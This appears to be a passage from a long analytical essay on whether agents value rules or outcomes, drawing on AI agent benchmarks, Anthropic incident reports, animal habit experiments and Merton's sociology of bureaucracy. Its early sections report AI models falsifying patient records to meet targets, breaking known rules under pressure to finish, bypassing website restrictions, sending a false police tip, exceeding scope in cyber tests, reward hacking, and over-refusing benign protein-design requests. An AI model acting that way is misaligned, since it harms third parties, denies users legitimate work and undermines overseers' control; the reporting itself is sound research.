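The study could distinguish attachment to a rule from desire for an outcome by including cases where following the rule achieves nothing. If the program had checked the login a moment earlier and nothing could have changed since, an agent that wanted safe payments would have little reason to check again, but an agent attached to the rule still would. The comments would have to give facts rather than orders. The study shows that trained values can override explicit instructions, but without such a test it doesn't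 show whether those values are desires about outcomes or about conduct.

GPT-5 mini was also among the steadiest models in the stock-trading tests, where it kept its profit goal despite environmental appeals. So it doesn't drift toward every good cause promoted in its context. It may give security more weight than emissions, or the unusually explicit trading prompt may have left less room for doubt.

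### When keeping the rule means missing the target

The coding agents could finish every task whichever value they favored, so a desire to finish gave them no reason to choose one value over the other. In other experiments, following the rule makes the goal harder to reach. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent has a performance target as well as ethical, legal or safety limits. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model treated the disqualifying test results of 25 others as errors, without evidence, and falsified their records.

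Among 12 models, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models were at 25% or above. Each scenario had one version that ordered the agent to reach the target and another that only described what depended on reaching it. In 473 pairs of runs, models committed violations 159 times with the order and 139 times without it, so obedience to an order explains little of the behavior. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it either, because when the models were later asked to judge their own violations, seven of the eleven that had committed any called at least 82% of theirs unethical.

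The setting could matter a great deal. When agents checked experimental results for a journal submission, 66.7% of runs contained violations, compared with 4.5% in a nearly identical task for a grant renewal. Li and colleagues suggest that models may perceive different risks or responsibilities in the two roles.

They also compared nine models with their predecessors. Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. The results don't show the steady increase one would expect if outcome-focused desires won more often as models became more capable, although successive versions also differ in training.

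Five of the models also appear in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design tests:

| Model | Benign protein-design requests refused | Runs with violations under a performance target |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 33.8% |

In the first four rows, models that refused more also broke fewer rules as agents, possibly because some developers put more weight on restrictions of every kind. Kimi, however, refused harmless requests most often, yet broke rules to meet a target in a third of its runs. Some of the refusals may have come from filters outside the models, but calling a model simply "rigid" or "outcome-focused" can still mislead, because a system can be very strict about one subject and careless about rules elsewhere.

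Li and colleagues recorded whether violations happened, but not whether they became more likely during a run. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about pressure to continue. The researchers gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In half of the main comparison runs, they also told the agent to keep going until it had finished, and sent automatic reminders if it stopped early.

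When the rule appeared only in an internal document, pressure to finish raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user stated the same rule, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. Half of the additional violations came before any reminder, so the initial instruction to finish was enough to produce them. Overseers can't assume that this kind of agent will follow a rule it has seen, because 98.3% of the violations under pressure to finish came after the agent had opened the relevant section of the document. In a sample of those runs, 89% of agents had written the rule down before breaking it.

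The agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification. An agent that breaks a company's rule to finish a user's task may want the result, but it may also be following a norm of doing what the user asks. The large difference between the two ways of stating the rule suggests that many of these agents gave more weight to the user's words than to the company's documents. The coding agents did nearly the reverse when they let comments in the code override their standing instructions. So a rule's source does not by itself determine whether an agent will follow it.

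### Claude's workarounds

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behavior outside simulated offices. During tests and internal work, Claude models got around access restrictions on real websites and submitted forms they should not have. Anthropic assessed the real-world impact as minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence, meaning that a model that couldn't finish a task as given worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

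Some incidents look more like misunderstandings than desires about outcomes overriding a norm. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted one form several times, despite instructions to stop before the final step, because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks. In that case, its instructions had not prohibited submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

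Anthropic considers earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In a September assessment of other incidents, Anthropic identified "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. If a model believes it is in a simulation, a rule against harming real systems will not restrain it, however much weight the rule has.

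A Russian news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), likens the October workarounds to reward hacking, in which a model meets the formal criterion for success in a way its developers did not intend. It also reports Anthropic's warning that a model's own explanations don't reliably reveal its motives. Anthropic is reviewing its training environments so that they don't reward models for getting around restrictions. The review would make sense if earlier training had rewarded workarounds, as the training argument for dominance predicts, but the review alone doesn't show that it did.

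### Training and surroundings compared

| Case | What training probably favored | What the surroundings pressed for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with an efficiency instruction | Security, as well as following instructions | Security | It abandoned the instruction |
| Grok Code Fast 1 with a privacy instruction | Following instructions, with perhaps less emphasis on privacy | More useful data | It abandoned the instruction |
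| Newer models with a profit goal | Following the system prompt | Lower emissions | Nearly all kept the goal |
| The same models continuing a drifted record | Following the system prompt, and continuing patterns | Lower emissions, by argument and example | Several drifted |
| Agents with performance targets | Both completing tasks and respecting limits, in different proportions | Meeting the target | Violations in 0% to 62.8% of runs |
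| Claude models facing blocked tasks | Completing tasks, and respecting restrictions | Finding a way to finish | Some worked around the restriction |

The entries about training are mostly guesses. Saebo and colleagues infer from the direction of GPT-5 mini's drift that it values security, so they cannot use that value as an independent explanation of the drift. Researchers who retrain a model avoid this problem because they know what they changed.

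The effects of an agent's surroundings are better established, because experimenters can vary them while using the same model. Experimenters changed how often agents kept to their instructions or rules by adding comments, replacing the record of earlier work or telling an agent to finish. In ordinary use, these pressures are unlikely to balance out. Lee and colleagues note that the standard advice on writing prompts for agents is to tell them to continue until the task is done. Few codebases have comments urging security above every important function.

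But surroundings can't fully explain why agents break rules. Without any added pressure to finish, six of the models in *Unfinished-Bench* broke between 50% and 66% of the rules they found in documents, while the other six broke between 0.5% and 6.2%. All 12 had the same tasks, tools and documents, so most of that gap must come from the models themselves. Differences in ability may explain some of it, since one of the models often failed to use its work tools at all. The low rates still show that an agent can read a rule, see that it blocks the task, and stop.

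## Habit, copying and approval: how following a rule becomes an end in itself

In the stock-trading tests, some language models kept pursuing profit after their instructions had changed, possibly because they were continuing a pattern. Animals and people also keep up actions that once had a purpose, and Merton thought something similar happened to officials whose procedures turned from means into ends. This persistence can come from habit or from a norm-following desire. A customer who always queues may do it without thinking about queues at all, and has a norm-following desire only if they want to be someone who doesn't push in.

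### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists detect habits with the outcome-devaluation test. A researcher trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets, then takes it away from the lever and makes the pellets worthless to it, either by feeding it until it is full or by making it feel sick after eating them. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing delivers no pellets, so the rat can't learn from tasting one and the test shows the effect of its earlier training. A rat that was pressing to get pellets should press less than one whose pellets are still good. If it presses just as much, the lever itself seems to be triggering the action.

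Adams (1982) gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500. After the pellets were devalued, the rats with less training pressed less, while those with more training pressed as much as rats that still wanted the pellets. Repetition alone had apparently led rats that first pressed to get pellets to keep pressing when they no longer wanted them.

The reward schedule matters too. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared ratio schedules, on which a reward comes after some number of lever presses, with interval schedules, on which a reward becomes available after some time and the next press collects it. Rats trained on interval schedules became insensitive to the value of the food, but rats trained on ratio schedules did not.

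One explanation is that interval schedules make it hard to notice that effort affects results. Suppose a reward becomes available after 10 seconds on average, and an animal presses *r* times a second at random moments. The average time between rewards is then

10 + 1/*r* seconds.

Pressing once a second produces about 5.5 rewards a minute, and pressing four times a second produces about 5.9. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in ten on average, the same increase in pressing raises the rate from 6 rewards a minute to 24.

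Having a choice also protects against habit. Rats that could work for either of two foods, using a different action for each, remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training. So the same species, doing similar work for similar food, may or may not form a habit depending on how the experimenter arranges the rewards. This partly supports the view that surroundings determine the direction of drift, at least for this kind of rigidity.

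### Planning and cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain these results with two ways of estimating what an action is worth. A planning system stores what leads to what, for example that pressing the lever delivers food to a tray and that going to the tray gets the food. It evaluates a press by following this chain to the end. A caching system stores only the amount of reward the animal can expect from each action in each situation, as a single number, and does not record what the reward is.

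Suppose a pellet is worth 1 point and pressing always produces one. Both systems assign a press a value of 1. When the pellet becomes worthless, the planning system can immediately recalculate the value of a press as 0, but the cached value stays at 1 until the animal presses again and experiences the new outcome.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system has the less uncertain estimate. Early in training, this is the planning system, because a single observation about the food changes its estimates for every action that leads to it. The caching system learns backward one step at a time. It estimates the value of pressing from the stored value of going to the tray, so its estimate for pressing can't be accurate until the stored value is.

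With more training, the caching system catches up. Neither system becomes fully certain, since the task might change and old observations become less relevant. But planning also has errors that practice doesn't remove. Searching a long chain of consequences takes memory and time, so the brain has to take shortcuts, and each step adds some inaccuracy. In the simulations, this extra error shifted control of the lever press to the cache, but not control of going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food. Rats do seem to stay sensitive to devaluation when going to the tray, though Daw and colleagues call this evidence less persuasive. With two actions and two foods, the animal has less experience of each, which hurts the caching system most and leaves planning in control.

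Evidence from brain lesions fits the division into two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive to it even after moderate training.

On this account, the overtrained rat presses the lever because it relies on an out-of-date forecast of reward, not because it has come to value pressing. It relies on the forecast because planning is error-prone, so we should expect an agent with more memory and time for planning to depend on such forecasts less. A very capable agent might still cache routine actions to save effort, but it could check them when a lot was at stake.

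### The trouble with human habits

The evidence that repetition produces habits in people is surprisingly weak. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, had 32 hungry volunteers press buttons in a brain scanner. One abstract image meant that a certain button earned M&Ms, and another that a different button earned corn chips, both on an interval schedule. Half trained for two short sessions on one day, and the other half for twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant.

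In a three-minute test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for the snack they were sick of, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. Both groups' ratings of the snack had fallen by similar amounts, so a difference in appetite for it doesn't explain the result. In the three-day group, part of the putamen, a region of the striatum, responded more to the images as training went on.

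For years this was the only experiment to show that longer training makes people's actions habitual. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce the effect, with 304 participants in total. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks, then the experimenter disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised each signal 33 times were no more likely to keep protecting the disconnected wrist than students who had practised it twice. Experiments with loud noises and with coins worth points had the same result.

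The remaining two experiments repeated the snack study as closely as the researchers could. In one, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times during training and the one-day group about 1,900 times. In the other, the figures were about 11,400 and 2,100. Both groups in both experiments pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted, and the amount of training made no detectable difference. The data were nearly four times as likely if the amount of training had no effect as if it had one. In a faster test at the end of the second experiment, participants pressed on average 22 out of 27 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

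De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people have no habits. Participants in all five experiments made some presses for things they no longer wanted. Three days may also be too short to form a new habit, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average. In another study, a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema predicted how much stale popcorn people ate there, but not how much they ate in a meeting room.

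The instructions may also matter. In both snack replications, participants heard every day that they didn't have to press if they didn't want more. In the original study, the three-day group had last heard this two days before the test. Tricomi and colleagues also tested people inside a noisy scanner, and stress can make deliberate control harder. Perhaps the volunteers in the replications had formed habits but could easily override them.

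Later work hasn't settled the matter. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and had no more success in detecting habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if they don't make the reward unattractive enough. For example, a participant who would still like a corn chip has a reason to press for one.

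This warning also applies to tests of language models. If a model carries on after a researcher tells it that a result no longer matters, the researcher has to check that the model believed the message. Still, some models do seem insensitive to a changed outcome, such as those that kept answering after Mohamadi and colleagues announced a penalty for wrong answers. Habits preserve whatever behavior was rewarded earlier, whether or not it involved following a rule.

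### Copying useless steps

People form habits by repeating an action many times, but they will also take up a useless action after watching someone else do it. If a demonstrator taps the lid of a puzzle box before opening it, many observers will tap the lid too, even when the tapping plainly does nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation. McGuigan and colleagues (2011), in *From over-imitation to super-copying*, found that adults copied irrelevant steps more faithfully than young children did.

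The age difference makes it less likely that copiers are just confused about cause and effect, since adults should understand a box better than a three-year-old does. But it doesn't show that they value the step for itself. An adult may copy everything to be safe, on the assumption that the demonstrator probably had some purpose in tapping, or may copy to please the experimenter. In both cases, the adult copies for the sake of an outcome. A better test would be to explain that the tapping is pointless, leave people alone with the box, and see who still taps.

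A rule can also lose its reason as people pass it on. In one study in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the starting text said that an imaginary people called Glerks do not like eating purple berries because they find them icky. Participants retold this in their own words, and further participants passed it on in a chain. Over the generations, descriptions of what Glerks like gave way to bare instructions. Later participants agreed more strongly that eating the berries was forbidden and that anyone who ate them should be punished.

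They were also more inclined to think that eating the berries was *unsafe*, although the original text mentioned only distaste. So some of them may have supported the rule because of a mistaken belief about outcomes. To an observer who knows the berries are harmless, someone who avoids them for fear of poisoning looks like a rule worshipper.

### Norms that people enforce

One way to tell a norm from a habit is to look at how people react when others break it. A person who always puts on the left shoe first doesn't resent those who start with the right. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes a model of human norm psychology with two parts. The first picks up signs that the local culture has a norm and works out what it requires. The second stores the norm and produces intrinsic motivations to comply with it and to punish violators, so people with such a psychology would want to keep the rule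 even without a further goal. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* adds that this machinery seems to work quickly and automatically in many respects. Speed is therefore a poor way to tell norms from habits, since a person may follow a norm without thinking and still care a great deal about it.

Enforcement may also explain why groups have so many rules with no obvious use, such as dress codes and food taboos. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated agents that learned by trial and error to forage for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm was delayed, so agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. They learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished violations,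 because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Obeying it had no direct benefit and deprived the agents of a source of food. Yet groups with this "silly rule" did better overall, because it gave their members more practice in spotting and punishing violations, and that skill carried over to the rule about poison. In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) reported that the benefit appears in the middle stages of learning. Agents that have just started don't enforce any rule well, and those with enough training presumably don't need the extra practice.

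A rule that looks pointless in each case can therefore serve a purpose for the group. But the agents did not need to understand that purpose or value the rule, because being punished for eating the harmless berries was reason enough to avoid them. An agent that could tell when nobody was around to punish it would do better by eating the berry, like the model described earlier that can tell which violations graders will catch.

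### Pride without an audience

People often follow norms when they are alone, and may feel good about it. Approval and disapproval can act as reward and punishment, and *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that they have spread norms this way since early in human history. That explains why people follow norms in front of others, but it is less obvious why they still do so in private, when no approval is coming.

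Byrnes offers an explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. On this view, the brain has a built-in reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. One part of it, Approval Reward, makes it rewarding when other people seem pleased with us and unpleasant when they seem displeased. The effect is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other.

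The signal then generalizes to people who aren't there. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street may imagine what a friend would think of them for returning it, and the thought is immediately a little rewarding, even if the friend never hears of it. Byrnes thinks such moments may occur thousands of times a day. They would lead people to take pride in following norms when no one is watching, and to shun those who break them.

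Byrnes argues that rewarding a machine for keeping rules would not have the same effect. If a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button on noticing that it had followed a rule, Byrnes expects that the robot would not come to take pride in following rules. It would acquire something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a ruthless streak underneath.

To see why, suppose the robot loses 1 point for the effort of keeping a rule and gets 3 points from the button if the owner notices. It then gains 2 points when the owner notices and loses 1 when the owner doesn't, so it does best to keep the rule only in view. Now suppose the robot also gets 1.5 points whenever it imagines its owner approving. It then gains half a point by keeping the rule in private, so it no longer needs an audience. The button, a behaviorist reward in Byrnes's sense, could not supply those extra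 points.

Byrnes connects this with the way agents come to value their own desires. The main effect of wanting something is usually that the agent becomes more likely to get it. An agent that wants a cure for cancer therefore has reason to want to go on wanting one, but only as a means to the cure. If the reward function can respond to thoughts, however, wanting to be honest can be rewarding in itself, which supports a desire about conduct regardless of its results.

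It is still puzzling that private rule-breaking doesn't slowly undo the lesson. A person who cheats alone and gets away with it should learn, as the robot would, that cheating is fine when nobody is looking. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests part of an answer, using the example of compassion. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers someone a small bubble tea in exchange for permission to vaporize a distant planet of peaceful aliens, and guarantees that nobody will ever know. Most people would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

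Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to recognize other people and their feelings when someone is physically present. When nobody is there, it keeps using what it has learned but stops updating it, so experiences without other people don't teach it that suffering out of sight is unimportant. If Approval Reward works the same way, getting away with something in private would do little to weaken it.

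The behavior Byrnes wants to explain is familiar, but the mechanism is a conjecture. It centers on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus whose existence Byrnes describes as hypothesized. It also does better at explaining why people follow norms than why they punish violators. Punishing somebody for dishonesty earns approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so enforcement may have needed something else to get started.

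Approval Reward also doesn't favor rules over outcomes in general. Byrnes uses it to explain how people carry out long-term plans. Someone saving for a car won't get it for months, but feels proud of the plan from the first week. Byrnes even suggests that a good way to make a person pursue goals more boldly is to let them know that others will admire it. So the same reward could make a person scrupulous in one circle of friends and ruthless in another. Norms that depend on it can also change when a person starts to admire different people.

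It is unclear whether AI will have anything comparable. Language models learn from human writing, and Byrnes accepts that they show some of the behavior typical of Approval Reward. He takes no position on whether that behavior would last as they become more powerful. An agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning would have Approval Reward only if its programmers put it in.

### Habits, copying and norms against the four tests

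| What sustains the behavior | Agent has both kinds of desire | Rule gains weight in conflict cases | Not the pursuit of another outcome | Survives greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Fails | Fails, though the action persists | Passes | Probably fails |
| Copying of useless steps | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Some support from adults |
| Fear of punishment, as in the berry simulation | Fails | Fails, though obedience increases | Fails | Fails if the agent can tell when it is unobserved |
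| A norm wanted for itself | Passes | Probably passes while people are learning it | Passes | Passes at human level, unknown beyond |

Adams's overtrained rats come close to a counterexample, because their behavior in the test served no other purpose and grew more rigid with practice. But a habit isn't a desire to keep a rule. An agent with that desire will look for another way to keep the rule when the usual one is blocked, whereas a rat with a habit has only a response to a lever, or an outdated estimate of what the lever will bring. If habits take over because planning is error-prone, better planning should weaken them. Habits are hard to produce in people, which fits that prediction, although the experiments on people differed from those on rats in many other ways.

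Norms that people want to follow for their own sake are a more serious challenge to consequentialist dominance. To show that a person has such a norm, we would have to rule out the desire for a good reputation, because Approval Reward also produces credit-seeking and blame avoidance, which are desires about outcomes. Suppose someone could secretly break a promise and be sure that everyone would still admire them for keeping it. They would break it if they wanted only the admiration, but not if they wanted to keep promises for their own sake. The desire to keep promises may have grown out of approval without being a desire for approval.

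Most people want many outcomes before they learn any norms. A child who used to grab a toy and now waits for a turn, even with no adult in the room, seems to have changed in the direction that the universal form of the dominance claim rules out. The age trend in over-imitation suggests that growing understanding doesn't automatically reverse such changes. But neither observation comes from following the same person through conflict cases over many years, so a defender of the claim can still suppose that the norm erodes later. Human examples are weaker evidence against the default claim about AI, because engineers cannot yet build Approval Reward into a machine.

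## Ritualism in bureaucracies, and organizations that drift the other way

Bureaucracies deliberately train their officials to follow rules. In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), Merton argued that this training can lead officials to value the rules for their own sake and to follow them even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose.

### How rules become absolutes

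Merton's four-step account begins with why organizations need rules. A large organization works only if its members can rely on one another to behave predictably, so it sorts individual cases into categories and has officials apply general rules to each category.

Officials need strong feelings about doing their duty and staying within their authority if they are to follow written rules reliably. Merton thought that organizations make these feelings stronger than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. This safety margin causes the feelings to shift from the organization's aims to the details of its rules. Following the rules, originally a means, becomes an end, which Merton calls the displacement of goals.

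Officials then treat the rules as absolutes and no longer ask what they are for. This does little damage in ordinary cases. In the third step, a case comes up that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, and the officials fail to adapt. The fourth step is the resulting paradox that the same features that make the organization efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927. The law required five years of continuous US residence, and officials held that he had broken it by going to Antarctica with Byrd. He had traveled on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a base called Little America on land Americans had explored and claimed. The naturalization bureau replied that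 it could not assume Little America was American soil.

The example fits the end of Merton's account well. A residence requirement presumably exists to check that applicants have settled in the country, and Balchen's work for an American expedition hardly suggested that he hadn't. But we can tell little from the example about how the officials felt. Merton took it from a newspaper report quoted in another book, and the bureau's stated reason was that recognizing Little America as American would have meant taking a position on an international question it had no authority to settle. An official with no devotion to the residence rule, who cared only about avoiding a diplomatic quarrel, might have refused Balchen too.

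Merton's remarks about resentment are better evidence that officials value rules. When an official gives a friend special treatment, colleagues call it favoritism or graft. Merton describes their anger as an immediate response to dishonesty, not one calculated for its effect on the organization. People who resent a violation probably hold a norm and are not just acting from habit. But a rule against favoritism has an obvious purpose, so officials can defend it angrily without being rigid.

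### Ritualism as giving up the goal

*Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) had already included ritualism in a broader classification of how people respond to their culture. It sorts responses by whether people accept the culture's goals, such as getting rich, and its approved means, such as honest work.

| Response | Cultural goals | Approved means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts |
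| Innovation | Accepts | Drops |
| Ritualism | Drops | Accepts |
| Retreatism | Drops | Drops |
| Rebellion | Replaces | Replaces |

"Innovation" here includes fraud and theft, since a thief wants what other people want but uses forbidden means. A ritualist, who has thoroughly absorbed the rules, finds the goal out of reach and stops pursuing it but keeps following the rules.

In the two-part score used earlier for a mixed agent, this kind of ritualist now puts less weight on outcomes (*a*), while the weight on the norm (*b*) may not have changed. The rule decides more of the cases where the two conflict because the desire for the outcome has weakened. That would count against the universal claim that outcome-focused desires always win. It is a weaker challenge to the claim about highly capable agents, because people who give up a goal as unreachable might take it up again if they became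 able to reach it.

Merton also describes the opposite change, and gives it more space. If a group cares a great deal about winning and little about how, its members will start to use any method that works. His examples are a football team that secretly injures the other side's star player and, in the extreme case, a person who cheats at solitaire by rearranging the cards. Merton thinks the cheaters usually still know the rules and may feel guilty, but the rules have lost most of their emotional support.

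In Merton's account, neither direction is the natural one. Goals and rules stay in balance as long as people get satisfaction both from reaching the goal and from pursuing it in the approved way. Too much emphasis on the goal produces cheating, and too much on the rules produces ritualism. Merton considers conformity to both the most common response in every society, since no society could last otherwise. He supports this theory with examples but does not measure how often groups move either way.

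### How common is the rigid official?

Later researchers looked for rule-bound officials and mostly found few. In *The Unbureaucratic Personality*, DeHart-Davis compares the type to Sasquatch and cites several studies suggesting that such people are rare in both public and private organizations.

Bozeman and Rainey (1998), in *Organizational Rules and the Bureaucratic Personality*, surveyed managers by mail and asked whether their organizations needed more rules. Managers in private organizations, mostly businesses, were more likely than public managers to want more rules, contrary to what theories of bureaucracy suggested. Preference for rules also varied with how alienated managers were and how many records their organizations kept. However, a manager who wants more rules isn't necessarily a ritualist, since some organizations have too few.

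Other findings fit parts of Merton's account better. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry, 2018) supports his view that organizations can make their members more compliant. But organizations want compliance in ordinary cases, and it is harder to show that it leads to rigidity in unforeseen ones. *Unbureaucratic Behavior in Times of Crisis* (2025) reports that public administrators typically make rules more flexible during a crisis, when Merton's account predicts the most trouble, so they seem to remember what at least some of the rules are for.

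### Avoiding complaints

Merton mentions another reason officials follow rules. Promotion by seniority, regular pay rises and a pension give them a career they can protect by staying out of trouble. An official who follows rules for this reason may not care about them at all.

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), the economist Clare Leaver works out how a similar motive could distort the decisions of officials who also want to do a good job. The officials she describes make whichever decision will keep interest groups quiet and mistakes out of public view.

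In the model, a regulator chooses between being tough on an electricity company, by opening a review that could cut its prices, and being generous, by doing nothing. Being tough is right if the company's costs are low and wrong if they are high, and the two are equally likely. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only an imperfect clue, which more able regulators read more accurately. The regulator wants to make the right decision, but also wants outsiders, such as future employers, to think well of their ability. The company exploits this by threatening to publicize any mistake if the regulator is tough, and staying silent if the regulator is generous.

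Suppose that half of regulators are able and read the clue correctly 90% of the time, while the other half read it correctly 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If all of them act on their clues, outsiders who see a generous decision learn nothing about the regulator's ability, and put the chance that the regulator is able at 50%. After a tough decision, they can work out whether it was right. Their estimate then becomes

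- 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% if it was right
- 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% if it was wrong.

A less able regulator whose clue points to low costs has a 60% chance of being right. If it is tough, the average estimate will be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, compared with 50% if it does nothing. For an able regulator, the average after a tough decision is 56%, so being tough is good for both the public and the regulator's reputation.

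If less able regulators care enough about reputation, they will sometimes do nothing when they should act. They won't always do nothing, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, and less able regulators would be tempted to be tough. The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes become public. A company that could expose only mistaken generosity would push less able regulators to be too tough. If outsiders learned about all mistakes or none, regulators could follow their clues. The model resembles the earlier case of graders who notice most harmful answers but few needless refusals.

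In an earlier version of the paper, Leaver (2007) tested the model on 99 American electric utilities in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. State commissions regulated the utilities' prices, and commissioners served fixed terms whose length varied by state. Commissioners with short terms need another job sooner, so reputation should matter more to them. The model therefore predicts that longer terms will lead to more reviews when companies' costs are falling. A rival theory holds that companies corrupt their regulators, and it predicts fewer reviews under longer terms because the two sides have more time to build trust.

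Longer terms were not associated with fewer reviews in any of Leaver's analyses, and in most of them, longer terms were more strongly associated with more reviews when costs were falling. By one estimate, lengthening terms from five years to six raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average, with a rise of 12 points for companies with the steepest cost reductions and no rise for those with the steepest cost increases. An additional year was also associated with household electricity bills that were about $20 a year lower.

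The records didn't consistently show whether a company or a commission had asked for a review. But if companies had requested the additional reviews to raise their prices, bills should have been higher where terms were longer. A more serious rival explanation is that commissioners who serve longer may learn to run reviews more easily. Leaver can't rule this out, but notes that in states that shortened their terms, reviews became less frequent soon afterwards, before commissioners could have lost much experience.

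These results support the idea that a desire to avoid criticism causes bad decisions, but those decisions were failures to act, and a commissioner who leaves prices alone isn't clinging to a rule. The same desire would produce rigid rule-following only where keeping the rule is the safest choice. It often is, because an official who followed the rule can cite it in their defense. DeHart-Davis mentions a study by the sociologist Alvin Gouldner in which factory foremen blamed written rules for orders that their workers disliked.

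### Blau's insecure officials

Peter Blau reached a related conclusion by watching officials at work. Swedberg (2023) describes the research in *Two Ways of Looking at Theory, Exemplified by The Dynamics of Bureaucracy*. In 1948 and 1949, Blau spent three months in each of two government offices of about 20 people. One helped unemployed people find jobs, and the other checked that employers obeyed a labor law.

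In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Blau argued that officials become rigid when they feel insecure in their relations with superiors and colleagues, and that attachment to the rules is not the main cause. Officials who were confident of their position could adapt procedures and accept new ones more easily.

This explanation makes a different prediction from Merton's. If officials are rigid because they have become devoted to the rules, the most devoted should be the most rigid. If insecurity is the cause, an anxious newcomer may be more rigid than a loyal veteran, and a supportive supervisor should make the newcomer more flexible. Merton's link between secure jobs and conformity doesn't contradict this, because a pension can make an official feel safe and also give them something to lose.

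Insecurity can also lead officials to break rules. In the law-enforcement office, officials were supposed to take difficult cases only to their supervisor, but they often asked one another for advice. Blau thought they did this because they didn't want to reveal their difficulties to the person who rated their work. Worry about a supervisor's opinion might make an official follow a visible procedure to the letter, but here it led officials to ignore a rule they could break discreetly, which a desire to keep rules would not explain.

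Two other episodes show officials in the employment office putting results first. In one, managers published the number of job referrals each employee made. This raised output, but the staff competed for referrals and neglected difficult cases, which managers partly corrected by giving those cases to a special unit. In the other, retold by DeHart-Davis, receptionists let jobless people come back sooner than the rules allowed. The receptionists felt they were doing some good, and their immediate supervisors went along with it. The head of the department stopped this after the office filled with clients and some receptionists treated people unequally, sometimes by race.

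The referral counts and the early return dates both moved officials toward outcomes, but different ones. The counts rewarded officials for a number that stood in for helping people, while the receptionists who gave early dates wanted to help the people in front of them and overlooked the effect on everyone else.

### Challenger and the acceptable seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA and the rocket's manufacturer had come to accept a known problem with these seals.

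Engineers first found hot gas damage to the seals after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They studied it and concluded the risk was acceptable, and the flights continued. When they found more damage later, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for each later flight.

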